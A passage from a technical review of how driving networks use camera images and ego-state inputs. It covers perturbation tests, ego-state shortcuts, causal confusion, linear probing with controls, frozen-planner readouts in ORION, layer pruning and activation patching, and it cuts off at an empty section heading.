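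They damaged the visual input in three ways, without retraining the model. Channel perturbations replaced the image with random noise or left it out. Information perturbations removed detail by shrinking the image and enlarging it again, or by discarding some of the visual tokens, which are lists of numbers the model computes from patches of the image. Structure perturbations kept all the tokens but scrambled their order or position labels.

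The open-loop test used nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives, and measured the average distance between the planned trajectory and the human driver's one, two and three seconds ahead. The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous situations such as a stopped car in the vehicle's path. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times and computed a safety score, where higher is better. The table shows selected results.

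| Visual input | Open-loop error | Closed-loop safety score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| No image | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Shrunk by 75%, then enlarged | 0.318 m | 1.132 | 83.9% |
| Shrunk by 90%, then enlarged | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| 90% of tokens discarded at random | 0.322 m | 1.396 | 78.8% |
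| All tokens shuffled | 0.318 m | 1.446 | 78.0% |
| Position labels shuffled | 0.317 m | 1.310 | 81.4% |
| Tokens shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

In open-loop tests, removing the image raised the error by only 2.2 centimetres, or 7 percent. The closed-loop score fell by about 15 percent. In one scenario with a stopped car ahead, the model slowed down when it had the image and drove on when it didn't, so the image clearly has some effect.

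He and colleagues conclude that safe closed-loop driving depends more on forming a meaningful representation of the scene than on fine visual detail. The figures don't clearly support this conclusion. A badly blurred image gave a lower safety score than no image, so the drop can't be due only to the loss of useful information. The blur may have misled the model. Shuffling large blocks of the image improved the score, which the researchers think may reflect more cautious driving. The model also crashed in more than three quarters of cases with a normal camera image, so it had little visually guided safety to lose. The paper covers only one model and doesn't report the spread between runs, so differences of a few percent may be noise.

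Blanking has two more general problems. A grey or noisy image is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the network needed the missing information. The average error can also stay the same when the output changes. For example, the trajectories before and after blanking can each be 30 centimetres from the human's, one to the left and one to the right. Measuring how far the trajectory moves is safer than comparing average errors.

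### The shortcut through the ego state

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a planner can perform on nuScenes without a camera. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command, and compared it with UniAD and VAD, two planners with perception heads. They also measured how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road, which the usual metrics don't capture.

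| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego state | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and ego state | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

On the usual scores, Ego-MLP matches planners that use six cameras, partly because 73.9 percent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually correct. UniAD without the ego state has almost three times Ego-MLP's average error, but it crosses the road edge less often (last column).

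The researchers then altered the inputs of a trained VAD. With blank images, its scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell from 45.5 and 47.0 to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images intact but gave it half the true speed, detection and mapping were unaffected and the planning error rose to 3.19 metres.

The blank-image result is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the speed result. Even an excellent planner should plan a shorter path when the speed input is halved, because a car covers less ground at lower speed. Setting the speed to zero gave an error of 6.16 metres, about twice the error at half speed, as expected if path length were roughly proportional to the speed supplied. A large response to a false speed therefore doesn't prove a shortcut. A plan that barely changes when every detector has failed is much harder to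 explain without one. VAD still depended somewhat on its cameras, since blanking them raised road-edge crossings from 2.47 to 3.71 percent.

In the gradient formulas for joint training, the steering or planning error multiplies every update to the front half of the network, which helps explain how this happens. If the ego state already gives nearly the right trajectory, that error is small and the camera layers have little to learn from. Li and colleagues saw signs of this in their simple planner. With the ego state, training converged very quickly, and the camera features were most active right around the car, often behind it. Without the ego state, they were most active on the road ahead.

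Designers have since tried to remove the shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaptiveAD, which makes one plan from scene features that exclude the ego state and another from features that include it, then combines the two plans. On nuScenes, setting the speed input to zero raised AdaptiveAD's error from 0.47 to 4.08 metres, compared with a rise from 0.61 to 5.54 for VAD. Both errors grew about ninefold, so AdaptiveAD's advantage comes mostly from its lower error when the speed input is correct. In the closed-loop simulator Bench2Drive, multiplying the speed input by 1.5 lowered VAD's driving score by 49 percent and AdaptiveAD's by 40 percent. Halving it lowered both scores by about 7 percent. The design seems to reduce dependence on the ego state in some conditions but doesn't eliminate it.

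Models that take in language have a similar weakness. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether vision-language models check a stated speed against the images. The models answered a question about the car's speed better when they were given the correct speed, but did worse than guessing when they were given a false one. Showing them five frames instead of one hardly helped, even though five frames contain evidence of speed and a single frame contains little. When asked about another vehicle, the models also gave numerical answers that followed the supplied speed of their own car more closely than the other vehicle's speed. These tests covered question answering but not path planning.

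### Causal confusion

The ego state is one example of a wider problem in imitation learning, or training a network to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can fit the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

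Past actions can mislead in the same way. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes during one unbroken stretch of 50. A network that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only twice, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it matches the driver on 99.8 percent of frames. In closed loop, the previous action is the network's own, so a network that starts out not braking never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Including the ego state in the input can cause it too, since the car's current deceleration largely reflects whether the driver is already braking.

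Observing something is formally different from setting it. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual. Researchers write the probability of braking in that case as P(brake | do(light on)). A network trained on recordings learns P(brake | light on), but P(brake | do(light on)) is what matters once the network drives for itself, because its own actions change which signals occur together.

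de Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions was better at predicting demonstrations kept out of its training than an otherwise identical network without those positions, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove much worse, covering a distance of 145 against 269 and averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4. More information made the open-loop score better and the driving worse. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same pattern as typical of causally confused networks.

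De Haan and colleagues propose training one network with many different combinations of inputs hidden, then finding the combination that works by driving with each or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. This requires inputs that separate cleanly into factors such as "brake light" and "pedestrian", but raw pixels don't. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where humans looked to guide the network's attention during training, so researchers evidently still consider the problem unsolved.

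Individual objects can also have too much influence. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined SparseDrive, a planner that detects other road users and plans from a list containing a set of features for each one. They zeroed one entry at a time and reran only the planning layers, for 4,016 entries in 81 frames. They used a geometric rule to classify which road users could affect the car, based on factors such as whether they were in its path or closing in on it. Zeroing the entries for road users that could affect the car changed the plan about 9.5 times as much, on average, as zeroing the others.

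In a typical frame, however, the most influential irrelevant road user changed the plan as much as an average relevant one. This comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets the largest of dozens of values against an average, but it shows how an average can hide a dangerous case. Removing the suspicious entries changed the usual open-loop error only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, so one could hardly have detected the problem from that score. The method also can't find a shortcut that involves something outside the list, such as a building.

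### A short protocol

These results suggest a set of tests for any planner that receives both images and an ego state. All steps except the last need only recorded drives.

1. **Blank the inputs separately.** Blank all the cameras, then each camera alone, since the planner may not use every one. Then hide the ego state and, separately, the history of past positions. Record how far the planned trajectory moves as well as how its error changes.

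2. **Swap the images between scenes.** Choose scenes A and B with the same speed, recent motion and navigation command, but in which the human drivers did different things, such as following a bend and driving straight on. Give the planner A's ego state with B's images, including any earlier frames it uses. If *f* is the planner, *x* the images, *e* the ego state and *y* the human trajectory, compute

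   R = ‖*f*(*x*_B, *e*_A) − *f*(*x*_A, *e*_A)‖ / ‖*y*_B − *y*_A‖

A value near 0 means the plan hardly responds to a change of scene that human drivers responded to. A value near 1 means the plan moves about as far as the human trajectories differ, but not necessarily towards *y*_B, so its direction needs a separate check. The images used here are ordinary photographs, unlike blank images.

3. **Swap the ego state.** Keep the images and take the speed from another scene. The path should change in length, but it should still follow the bend and stop before an obstacle.

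4. **Run controls.** Swap images between scenes in which the drivers did the same thing, which shows how much the plan moves when it shouldn't. If the planner involves random sampling, also repeat it on identical inputs. Train a small network on the ego state alone and compare its scores with the planner's.

5. **Repeat the blanking in closed loop**, with turns and obstacles. On a straight, empty road, even a planner that uses its cameras well may produce the same path without them.

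If blanking the cameras makes the detection and mapping scores collapse, but the trajectory changes no more than in the controls and the car crashes about as often as one driven by the ego-state network, the planner is bypassing the images. If the trajectory does respond to the images, the planner may still bypass one perception stage, because image features can reach the planning layers by another route. A tester can check this by keeping the images unchanged and replacing only the stage's output, such as its list of detected objects, with the output from a scene that calls for a different manoeuvre. If the trajectory stays the same across many such pairs of scenes, the planner isn't using that stage.

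## Reading out what each layer holds

If swapping the camera images between two scenes changes the planned trajectory, information about the road reaches the output. It may change form many times before it gets there. PilotNet takes in 39,600 numbers and outputs one, a steering command, so it must convert the position of the lane into that command somewhere between input and output.

The usual tool for following this is the linear probe, a linear model trained on one layer's activations to predict a chosen quantity. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, credit the technique to Alain and Bengio, who used it in 2016 to study how the layers of an image classifier separate its categories.

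### Fitting a linear probe

The researcher first chooses which quantities to look for. Some should describe the scene, such as the car's offset from the lane centre or the distance to the car ahead, and others the action, such as the steering command or the curvature of the planned path. A simulator supplies exact values for all of them, while real recordings need labels.

The researcher then freezes the driving network, runs it on many recorded frames, and saves each layer's activations. Let *z*ᵢ be the activations of one layer for frame *i*, and *q*ᵢ the true value of the quantity. The probe predicts *q̂*ᵢ = *w* · *z*ᵢ + *b*, and fitting it means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize

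Σ (*w* · *z*ᵢ + *b* − *q*ᵢ)² + λ‖*w*‖²

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is ridge regression. For a category, such as whether a pedestrian is present, a linear classifier replaces the regression.

The score comes from frames that played no part in the fitting:

R² = 1 − Σ (*q*ᵢ − *q̂*ᵢ)² / Σ (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)²

where *q̄* is the average of *q*. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve for each quantity.

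The layers differ greatly in size, which complicates comparisons along the curve. A probe on PilotNet's first convolution would have 72,912 weights, and a probe on its last hidden layer would have 10. With more weights than examples, a linear model can usually fit its training labels exactly, even if they are random. Zhang, Leng and colleagues had this problem when they probed Alpamayo 1.5, a driving VLA, in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026). Their probe had 73,728 weights but only 38,688 training examples, so the penalty mattered a great deal. They chose λ by testing the probe on driving clips left out of the fitting.

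Researchers often shrink the activations before fitting, usually by averaging over positions in the image, which saves storage but discards information. Averaging the 18 columns of PilotNet's fifth convolution, for example, would leave 64 numbers that could show that a lane mark is in view but hardly where it is. A low score for lane offset would then be due to the averaging, not the network.

### Controls

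A high probe score means little without a baseline, and the most basic baseline is the score of a probe on the raw input. In the five-pixel network described earlier, a probe with the weights −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 could recover the offset perfectly from the pixels alone. Real images are rarely that easy to read, but PilotNet's layers can still only work with information that was in the image. A score that rises with depth therefore shows that the layers have put this information into a form the probe can read more easily, and the size of the rise depends on how well a probe on the input does. For this reason, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the raw-input score from every result.

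An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, is a stricter baseline than raw pixels. Random filters still preserve much of the image, sometimes in a form that suits a linear probe better than pixels do, so only the probe's improvement over the untrained copy shows what training contributed.

To test the probe itself, the researcher shuffles the labels (the values of *q*) among the frames, fits the probe again and scores it on new frames. The score should drop to about zero. Zhang and colleagues shuffled their labels within each scene, so that the probe couldn't score better just because some scenes were harder than others.

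How the data are split matters at least as much. Neighbouring frames in a recording look almost identical. Suppose a dataset has 50 routes with 40 frames each, and the navigation command stays the same throughout each route. If a researcher assigns frames at random to five folds and tests on one fold at a time, about 32 frames from each test frame's route are in the training data. A probe could then recognise the route from roadside buildings and get the command right without any information about turning. Putting all frames from a route in the same fold prevents this. Theodoridis and colleagues went further and tested their probes in a simulated town that did not appear in the training images.

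### An early test on driving encoders

Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020), in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, applied linear probes to the front part, or encoder, of driving networks. They trained the encoders on about 50 hours of driving by an expert program in the CARLA simulator. One version learned by behaviour cloning, or copying the expert's steering, acceleration and braking. Another was an inverse model, which took two consecutive frames and learned to predict the action that led from one to the next.

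The researchers then froze each encoder and fitted probes for four quantities:

- whether a pedestrian was in the car's lane within 10 metres
- whether a vehicle was in the lane within 10 metres
- whether a red light within 10 metres applied to the car
- the angle between the car and its lane

The probes were trained on about 36,000 labelled images from the training town and tested in a town that neither the encoder nor the probes had seen. The table gives the average error for the angle and F1 scores for the three hazards. An F1 score combines misses and false alarms into one number out of 100.

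| Encoder | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Red light | Angle, left turns | Angle, straight | Angle, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26 | 50 | 42 | 11.4° | 1.9° | 24.7° |
| Trained to classify photographs | 37 | 75 | 47 | 11.7° | 2.8° | 25.6° |
| Behaviour cloning | 47 | 81 | 75 | 4.9° | 1.2° | 6.3° |
| Inverse model | 49 | 78 | 70 | 3.6° | 0.5° | 3.8° |

The untrained encoder scored 50 on vehicles with random weights, so a similar score from a trained encoder would not show that training had helped. Compared with this baseline, learning to drive clearly made red lights and lane angle easier to read out, although the encoder was trained without labels for either. The pedestrian score also improved, but 47 is still poor given that a car must not hit pedestrians.

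The choice of driver made a large difference. In a separate comparison with 20 hours of driving, an inverse model trained on the expert's actions scored 73 for red lights, against 59 for one trained on random driving. The error in the angle on left turns was 3.0° for the expert-trained model and 8.5° for the other. Representing the lane is less useful to a network when the car in its training data ignores the lane.

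Xiao and colleagues probed only the encoder's final output, so their results don't show how information develops from layer to layer. The encoder also received the car's speed and navigation command, so some of the red-light score could come from the car having slowed down. The untrained encoder is a partial check on this.

### How a decision can look like perception

In one of the two five-pixel networks, the first layer outputs the final steering command. A probe can recover the offset from that command by multiplying it by −100, with an R² of 1. The probe therefore gets the same score on a layer that represents the road as on one that outputs the steering command.

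This also happens, less completely, when the command depends on several things. Suppose a car keeps its lane by the rule

1/*r* = −*k*₁*e* − *k*₂θ

where *e* is its offset from the lane centre and θ is its heading relative to the lane. (θ stood for a network's weights earlier.) Let *e* and θ be independent, and let the two terms *k*₁*e* and *k*₂θ have the same variance *V*. The command *c* = 1/*r* then has variance 2*V*. When a probe has only one number to work with, its R² is the squared correlation between that number and the target:

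R² = Cov(*e*, *c*)² / (Var(*e*) · Var(*c*)) = *k*₁² Var(*e*)² / (Var(*e*) · 2*V*) = *k*₁² Var(*e*) / 2*V* = 0.5

The last step uses *k*₁² Var(*e*) = *V*. So a layer that contains only the steering command gives an R² of 0.5 for the offset and, by the same calculation, for the heading. A researcher who found those scores might well report that the layer holds a rough picture of the road.

If the two terms contribute unequally, the R² for the offset equals its share of the command's variance. On a road where the offset accounts for 90 percent of that variance, the R² would be 0.9 for a layer that holds only the command.

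The opposite mistake is also possible. If a layer holds *e* and θ as two separate numbers, a probe recovers the command with an R² of 1 by doing the weighting and adding itself, even if no part of the network has computed the command yet.

A better test for this case is to read out *d* = *k*₁*e* − *k*₂θ, which is uncorrelated with the command because the two variances cancel. A layer that holds only the command scores 0 for *d*, and a layer that holds both offset and heading scores 1. For example, a car to the right of the centre that is already pointing back to the left by just enough needs no correction, and neither does a car in the middle of the lane pointing straight ahead. The two cars have the same command but different values of *d*.

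With real data, a researcher can predict each scene quantity from the network's own output, subtract the prediction, and probe each layer for the remainder. If a layer scores well on the remainder, it holds more about the scene than can be predicted from the output. Without this step, even a complete set of curves is hard to interpret. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) fits one probe for physical quantities and another for the trajectory at each layer of a model that generates traffic scenarios. It treats the layer where a quantity first scores well as a sign of where that quantity emerges. But if the trajectory largely determines the quantity, the rise in score could instead mark where the trajectory becomes readable.

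This doubt also applies to the results of Xiao and colleagues. Pedestrians, vehicles and red lights are all reasons to brake, so a probe would get some score for each even if the encoder held only a signal to brake. It would also raise false alarms, because it couldn't tell one reason for braking from another. The hazard scores don't show how much of the encoder's content is just a signal to brake.

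### Information that nothing uses

Even when a layer holds a description of the road, later layers may not use it. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a driving system made of two networks. The designers trained the first, a feature extractor, to predict lane lines, road edges, the car ahead and the car's own future path. They then froze it and fed its features to a second network, which outputs the curvature and acceleration. The system displays the predicted lane lines but does not steer by them. A probe for lane lines on the extractor's features would almost certainly score well, because the extractor was trained to predict them, but it would score just as well if the second network did not use the lane information in those features.

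Theodoridis and colleagues found a clear case of information that a probe could read but the model didn't use. They tested five small vision-language models, one of them in two versions and another tuned for driving, on pairs of simulated images that differed in only one detail, such as which of a truck's rear blinkers was on. With the truck 5 metres away, a probe on the final layer of one model, InternVL3.5, identified the blinker almost perfectly, but the model itself did little better than chance when asked which blinker was on.

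The researchers call this a cognitive failure, and use "perceptual failure" for cases where the probe fails as well. The distinction helps with repairs, since a better camera network wouldn't help with the blinker. But these models answer questions and don't drive, so a driving planner could have a quite different rate of such failures.

Matched images remove many accidental correlations, but they don't separate perception from decision in a driving network. Adding a pedestrian in front of the car changes both the scene and the correct action. A researcher would also need pairs in which the scene changes but the correct action stays the same, such as when a pedestrian is added to a distant pavement.

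A probe can also score low when the information is present. Alpamayo plans by refining random noise into a trajectory, so different noise gives different candidates. Zhang and colleagues used probes to pick the candidate closest to the human driver's path from a set of 16. With one camera, a random choice had an average error of 3.76 metres. A linear probe given the coordinates of the finished trajectories did worse, at 4.07 metres, while a small neural network given the same coordinates reached 3.22 metres.

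The coordinates gave the linear probe a complete description of the candidate trajectories, but it couldn't combine the numbers in the way the task required. Choosing the candidate closest to the average of all 16 gave 3.21 metres, and distance from an average is not a linear function of the coordinates.

### Curves across the layers of camera-based models

Theodoridis and colleagues also probed every layer of their models, from the vision encoder, through the projector (a small network that converts image features into the language model's format), to the end of the language model. They rescaled the accuracies so that 0 percent means chance and 100 percent means perfect.

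When a pedestrian or traffic barrel was within 20 metres, the researchers could read its presence almost perfectly by the middle or late layers of the vision encoder. The number of pedestrians became clearer in later layers. In Ovis2.5, at 10 metres, the score for reading this number rose from 67.6 percent at layer 12 of the language model to about 87.8 percent at layer 16. The direction a pedestrian was facing was hard to read at any layer when the researchers averaged over the whole image.

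For the truck's blinkers at short range, the depth at which a probe can find the information depends on how the activations are averaged. When the researchers averaged them over the whole image, the score stayed near zero throughout the vision encoder, then jumped from about 10 to 90 percent within one or two layers in the middle of the language model. But when they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the vision encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL already scored about 85 and 73 percent at 5 metres. The information was therefore present well before the jump, as a difference between two places in the image, and the language model later turned it into a form that a probe could find without knowing the place.

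These models are designed with a distinct encoder and language model, but the researchers mostly could not tell from the curves where one component ended and the next began. The model tuned for driving behaved much like the others. These findings resemble what NVIDIA's engineers described and are better documented, but the models perform a different task and rely much less on end-to-end training for driving.

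Different scene quantities can also be easiest to read at different layers. *StrataVLA* (2026) probed a camera-based model that controls a robot arm. The orientation of surfaces was easiest to read at layer 4 and changes in depth at layer 9, while the error in locating an object fell from 3.75 centimetres at layer 8 to 2.64 at layer 15. The designers feed extra geometric information into layers 2, 8 and 13, so these results partly reflect that choice.

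In Alpamayo, Zhang and colleagues probed the 36 layers of the module that refines the trajectory. Deep layers gave better predictions of a candidate's final quality than shallow ones, but the best layer changed from one refinement step to the next. After the first step, the probes put only 64.7 percent of pairs of candidates in the right order with one camera and 59.2 percent with four, where guessing would give 50. Using the probes to choose a trajectory still reduced the average error by 17.8 percent with one camera and 13.4 percent with four, compared with a random choice.

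### The network's own planner as a readout

Researchers train a probe separately from the network, so it may have abilities that the network's later layers lack. An alternative is to feed an intermediate layer's activations to the network's own unchanged planner and look at the trajectory it produces. Babu, Coors and colleagues at Bosch and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology did this with ORION, a driving VLA, in *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026). They adapted the idea from the logit lens, which uses a language model's own output layer to turn its intermediate activations into words.

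ORION takes images from six cameras. A vision network and two perception heads, one for moving objects and one for the map, turn the images into several hundred tokens. These pass through a 32-layer language model together with a fixed text prompt and one special token at the end. The last layer's output for the special token is a list of 4,096 numbers called the planning token. A small planner turns this list into six positions covering the next three seconds. The planner receives nothing else from the language model, so the planning token must contain everything the language model contributes to the trajectory.

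The token is part of the residual stream, so with *z*₀ as its starting value and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on as the layers' updates, its value after layer ℓ is

*z*_ℓ = *z*₀ + *u*₁ + … + *u*_ℓ

The researchers took the token at each of these 33 stages, or hidden states, applied the model's usual final normalization, and passed the result to the frozen planner. They measured the average distance between the six resulting positions and the true ones. They also fitted a linear probe at every stage to predict the navigation command, which has six possible values, such as turning left or following the lane. The main set had 2,000 frames, with 400 from each of five families of driving scenarios in the Bench2Drive benchmark.

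| Hidden state | Accuracy of command probe | Error with frozen planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first layer) | 16.7% (chance) | 6.23 m |
| 1 (after the first layer) | 97.7% | higher than at state 0 |
| 32 (after the last layer) | not stated; the peak over all states is 98.6% | 2.11 m |

The command was readable almost at once, while the trajectory error fell slowly. Half of the total reduction had come by hidden state 15 for merging, overtaking, emergency braking and traffic signs, and by state 17 for giving way. The error was lowest at the final state in all five families, after a sharp rise at states 29 to 31 that the researchers report but do not explain.

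Babu and colleagues contradict themselves about the start of this curve. They call 6.23 metres at state 0 the maximum, but also write that the error at state 1 was worse. A later experiment in the same paper supports the second statement. On a different set of 500 frames, the error was 8.51 metres after the first layer and 2.17 metres after the last. The 8.51 metres can't fill the gap in the table because the frames differ, but 6.23 metres is best treated as the starting error, not the largest.

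At state 0, the special token has received nothing from the images and is the same for every frame, so the planner can only produce one fixed set of paths. The evaluation then uses the true navigation command to select one of them. The starting error of 6.23 metres therefore comes from predicting the same path for every left turn, the same path for every right turn, and so on. After the first layer, the token contains information about the scene, but the planner's error is higher than at state 0.

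That makes sense if the curve measures how compatible each layer's tokens are with the planner, but it would be strange if the curve measured how much information about where to drive each layer holds. The planner was trained only on tokens that had all 32 updates, so a token with one update is in a format that was absent from its training. The same difficulty arises when someone joins the front of one network to the back of another without a translating layer. The gradual improvement also doesn't show that planning happens bit by bit across the layers, because a partial sum tends to get closer to the full sum as more terms are added.

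The probe's 97.7 percent accuracy on the command also needs careful reading, because the way Babu and colleagues split the data may have inflated it. That accuracy seems high, since images from a junction often don't show which way the route will go unless the car has already chosen a lane or begun to turn. The prompt never contains the command, and the researchers stress that the model must therefore have worked it out from other inputs. However, they assigned individual frames to the five folds without keeping routes together, so the probe may have learned to match surroundings to routes. They acknowledge this, and also that they standardized the activations before the split, which lets a little information about the test frames into the training. It is unknown how accurate the probe would be if the data were split by route.

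The command probe gives no useful result for three of the five families. About 99 percent of the overtaking frames had the same command, so a probe that always predicted that command would almost always be right.

Even in a flawless version of this experiment, early readability in the language model would be weak evidence of where in ORION perception takes place. The vision network and both perception heads come before the language model, so most of the perception may well be over before hidden state 0. The special token can then draw on all their output in the language model's first layer.

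### Translating the first layer for the planner

Babu and colleagues tested the compatibility explanation by training small networks to translate the activations after the first layer into a form the planner could use. They kept the planner frozen and trained on 3,536 separate scenes. One network, an adapter, received only the special token, while a larger one, a resampler with about 40 million parameters, received all 599 tokens.

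| What the planner received | Average error |
|---|---|
| First-layer planning token, unchanged | 8.51 m |
| First-layer planning token through the adapter | 3.47 m |
| All first-layer tokens through the resampler | 2.98 m |
| Final-layer planning token | 2.17 m |

The adapter closed about 79 percent of the gap between the first and last layers, and the resampler closed about 87 percent. Much of the information the planner needs is therefore available after one layer, so the 8.51 metres is mainly due to the format of that information.

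The resampler's result is harder to interpret than the adapter's because the resampler, with 40 million parameters and access to every token, could be doing some of the planning itself. The same objection applies to any powerful probe. The adapter is smaller and uses only one token, but it isn't linear, so it could add some computation too. Even the resampler's error was 0.81 metres (37 percent) larger than the full model's, so the other 31 layers contribute something that these translations didn't reproduce.

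To find out which tokens the resampler relied on, Babu and colleagues hid some of them without retraining it. The error was 3.13 metres with only the 529 vision tokens and 5.92 metres with only the planning token. The planning token holds more information at this stage than the second figure suggests, since the adapter reached 3.47 metres from that token alone. The resampler had learned to work with the full set, and hiding nearly all of it produced input unlike what it was trained on. Babu and colleagues warn about this effect, and the gap between their two planning-token results shows how large it can be.

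### Removing layers

If the frozen-planner curve showed how much each layer contributes, it should also show which layers the model doesn't need. The researchers tested this by deleting layers and running the shortened model. They compared several ways of choosing which layers to delete, this time on 800 frames.

One method removed the layers whose own readouts were worst, targeting the late peak at hidden states 29 to 31. Removing just one of these layers raised the error by 27 percent. That layer's output was of little direct use to the planner, but later layers depended on it.

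Another method looked at how much each layer changed the direction of the planning token. The measure is the cosine between the token before and after the layer, which is 1 if the direction stays the same. Removing the layers with the highest cosine first worked much better:

- With four layers gone, the error stayed within about 1 percent of the full model's.
- With eight gone, it rose from 2.06 to 2.17 metres, about 5 percent. The language model ran 1.33 times as fast, taking 373 milliseconds per pass instead of 498.
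- Beyond about twelve, every method of choosing layers gave clearly worse trajectories.

The eight removed layers came mostly from the middle and upper middle of the stack, where the frozen-planner readout improves. Removing them, a quarter of the language model's layers, caused little increase in open-loop error. An improving readout across a group of layers therefore doesn't show that the model needs those layers.

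The language model takes about half of the time per frame, so the researchers estimate that shortening it would make the whole system only 1.13 times faster. They didn't measure this speed-up. They found no statistically clear loss in any scenario family, but with 160 frames per family they could easily have missed a small one. They tested a single trained copy of ORION, and only in open loop, so it is unknown whether the shortened model would still brake in time.

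## Changing activations to see which layers drive the output

As the test with the truck's blinkers showed, a probe can find information in a layer that the model doesn't use. To show that the driving output depends on the information in that layer, a researcher has to change the layer's activations, run the rest of the network on the changed values, and measure how much the output changes.

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes a study that used both probes and interventions on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Probes could read the best move several turns ahead from the engine's network, and interventions showed that its output depends on this information in certain positions. In driving networks, however, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports that some internal features that respond to changes in the image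 don't translate cleanly into braking.

### Three ways to change a layer

As before, a cut splits the network into a front part *h* and a back part *g*, with activations *z* = *h*(*x*) between them. An intervention replaces *z* with *z*′, and its effect is

Δ = ‖*g*(*z*′) − *g*(*z*)‖

If the output is a trajectory, Δ can be the average distance in metres between the old and new positions.

One option is to replace some activations with their average over *N* frames. If *S* is the chosen set of units or tokens, then

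*z*′_S = (1/*N*) Σ *z*_S(*x*ᵢ)

and everything outside *S* stays as it was. This removes what is particular to the current scene. Setting the activations to zero would be simpler but riskier. If a unit normally varies between 40 and 60, the later layers have never received a zero from it, while 50 is an ordinary value. The control is to average the same number of units chosen at random, since any damage of that size might move the output.

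Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VLG-Drive*, tested a planner that reads 1,530 cells of image features from three cameras by replacing the features of some cells with the average for the same camera. Replacing the 5 percent of cells that received the most attention moved the planned positions by 0.717 metres on average. Replacing the same number of random cells moved them by 0.066 metres, and replacing the least-attended 5 percent moved them by 0.0009 metres. The test used only about a dozen scenes, but the differences are very large. It shows which parts of the image matter to the planner, but not which layers matter, because the researchers replaced the features in every layer of the planner at once.

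Activation patching uses another scene instead of an average. The researcher runs the network on scenes A and B, then runs A again with some activations copied from B:

*z*′_S = *z*_S(*x*_B), with all other activations from *x*_A

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) measures the effect as the change in a chosen score and notes that this takes a full extra run for every layer and position. ORION, with 32 layers and 599 tokens, would need 19,168 runs for a single pair of scenes.

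In PilotNet, no connection skips a layer, so replacing all of a layer's activations with those from scene B gives *g*(*h*(*x*_B)), the network's output for B. This result is the same at every layer, so it can't distinguish one layer from another. Patching is informative only when it replaces part of what reaches the output, such as the tokens for one car.

Patching also needs controls. One is to copy a run's own activations back into it, which should change nothing. *VLADriveBench* (2026) did a similar check with a driving model's written explanation, and reinserting the model's own text left the trajectory identical. Another control is to patch in activations from a scene with different surroundings but the same correct action, which helps show whether the particular content matters. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of language models, includes similar controls to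 separate the effect of a correct activation from the effect of any change.

The third intervention uses a probe's weights. If a probe predicts a quantity as *q̂* = *w* · *z* + *b*, the researcher can add a multiple of *w* to the activations:

*z*′ = *z* + α*w* / ‖*w*‖²

The probe's prediction rises by exactly α, to *w* · *z* + α + *b*. If the probe predicts lane offset in metres, setting α = 1 shifts the predicted position of the car one metre to the right. If the network uses the offset at this layer, it should steer left. As a control, the same test can use a random vector of the same length, or the weights of a probe fitted to shuffled labels.

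Moving activations along the direction that best predicts a quantity can also change something else. Suppose one activation holds offset plus brightness and another holds brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so *w* = (1, −1). Moving the car itself one metre to the right would change the activations by (1, 0), but moving the activations along *w* to raise the probe's output by one metre changes them by (0.5, −0.5). This corresponds to a car one metre further right in a darker scene, and the output may change because of either difference.

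### Unfamiliar activations and open routes

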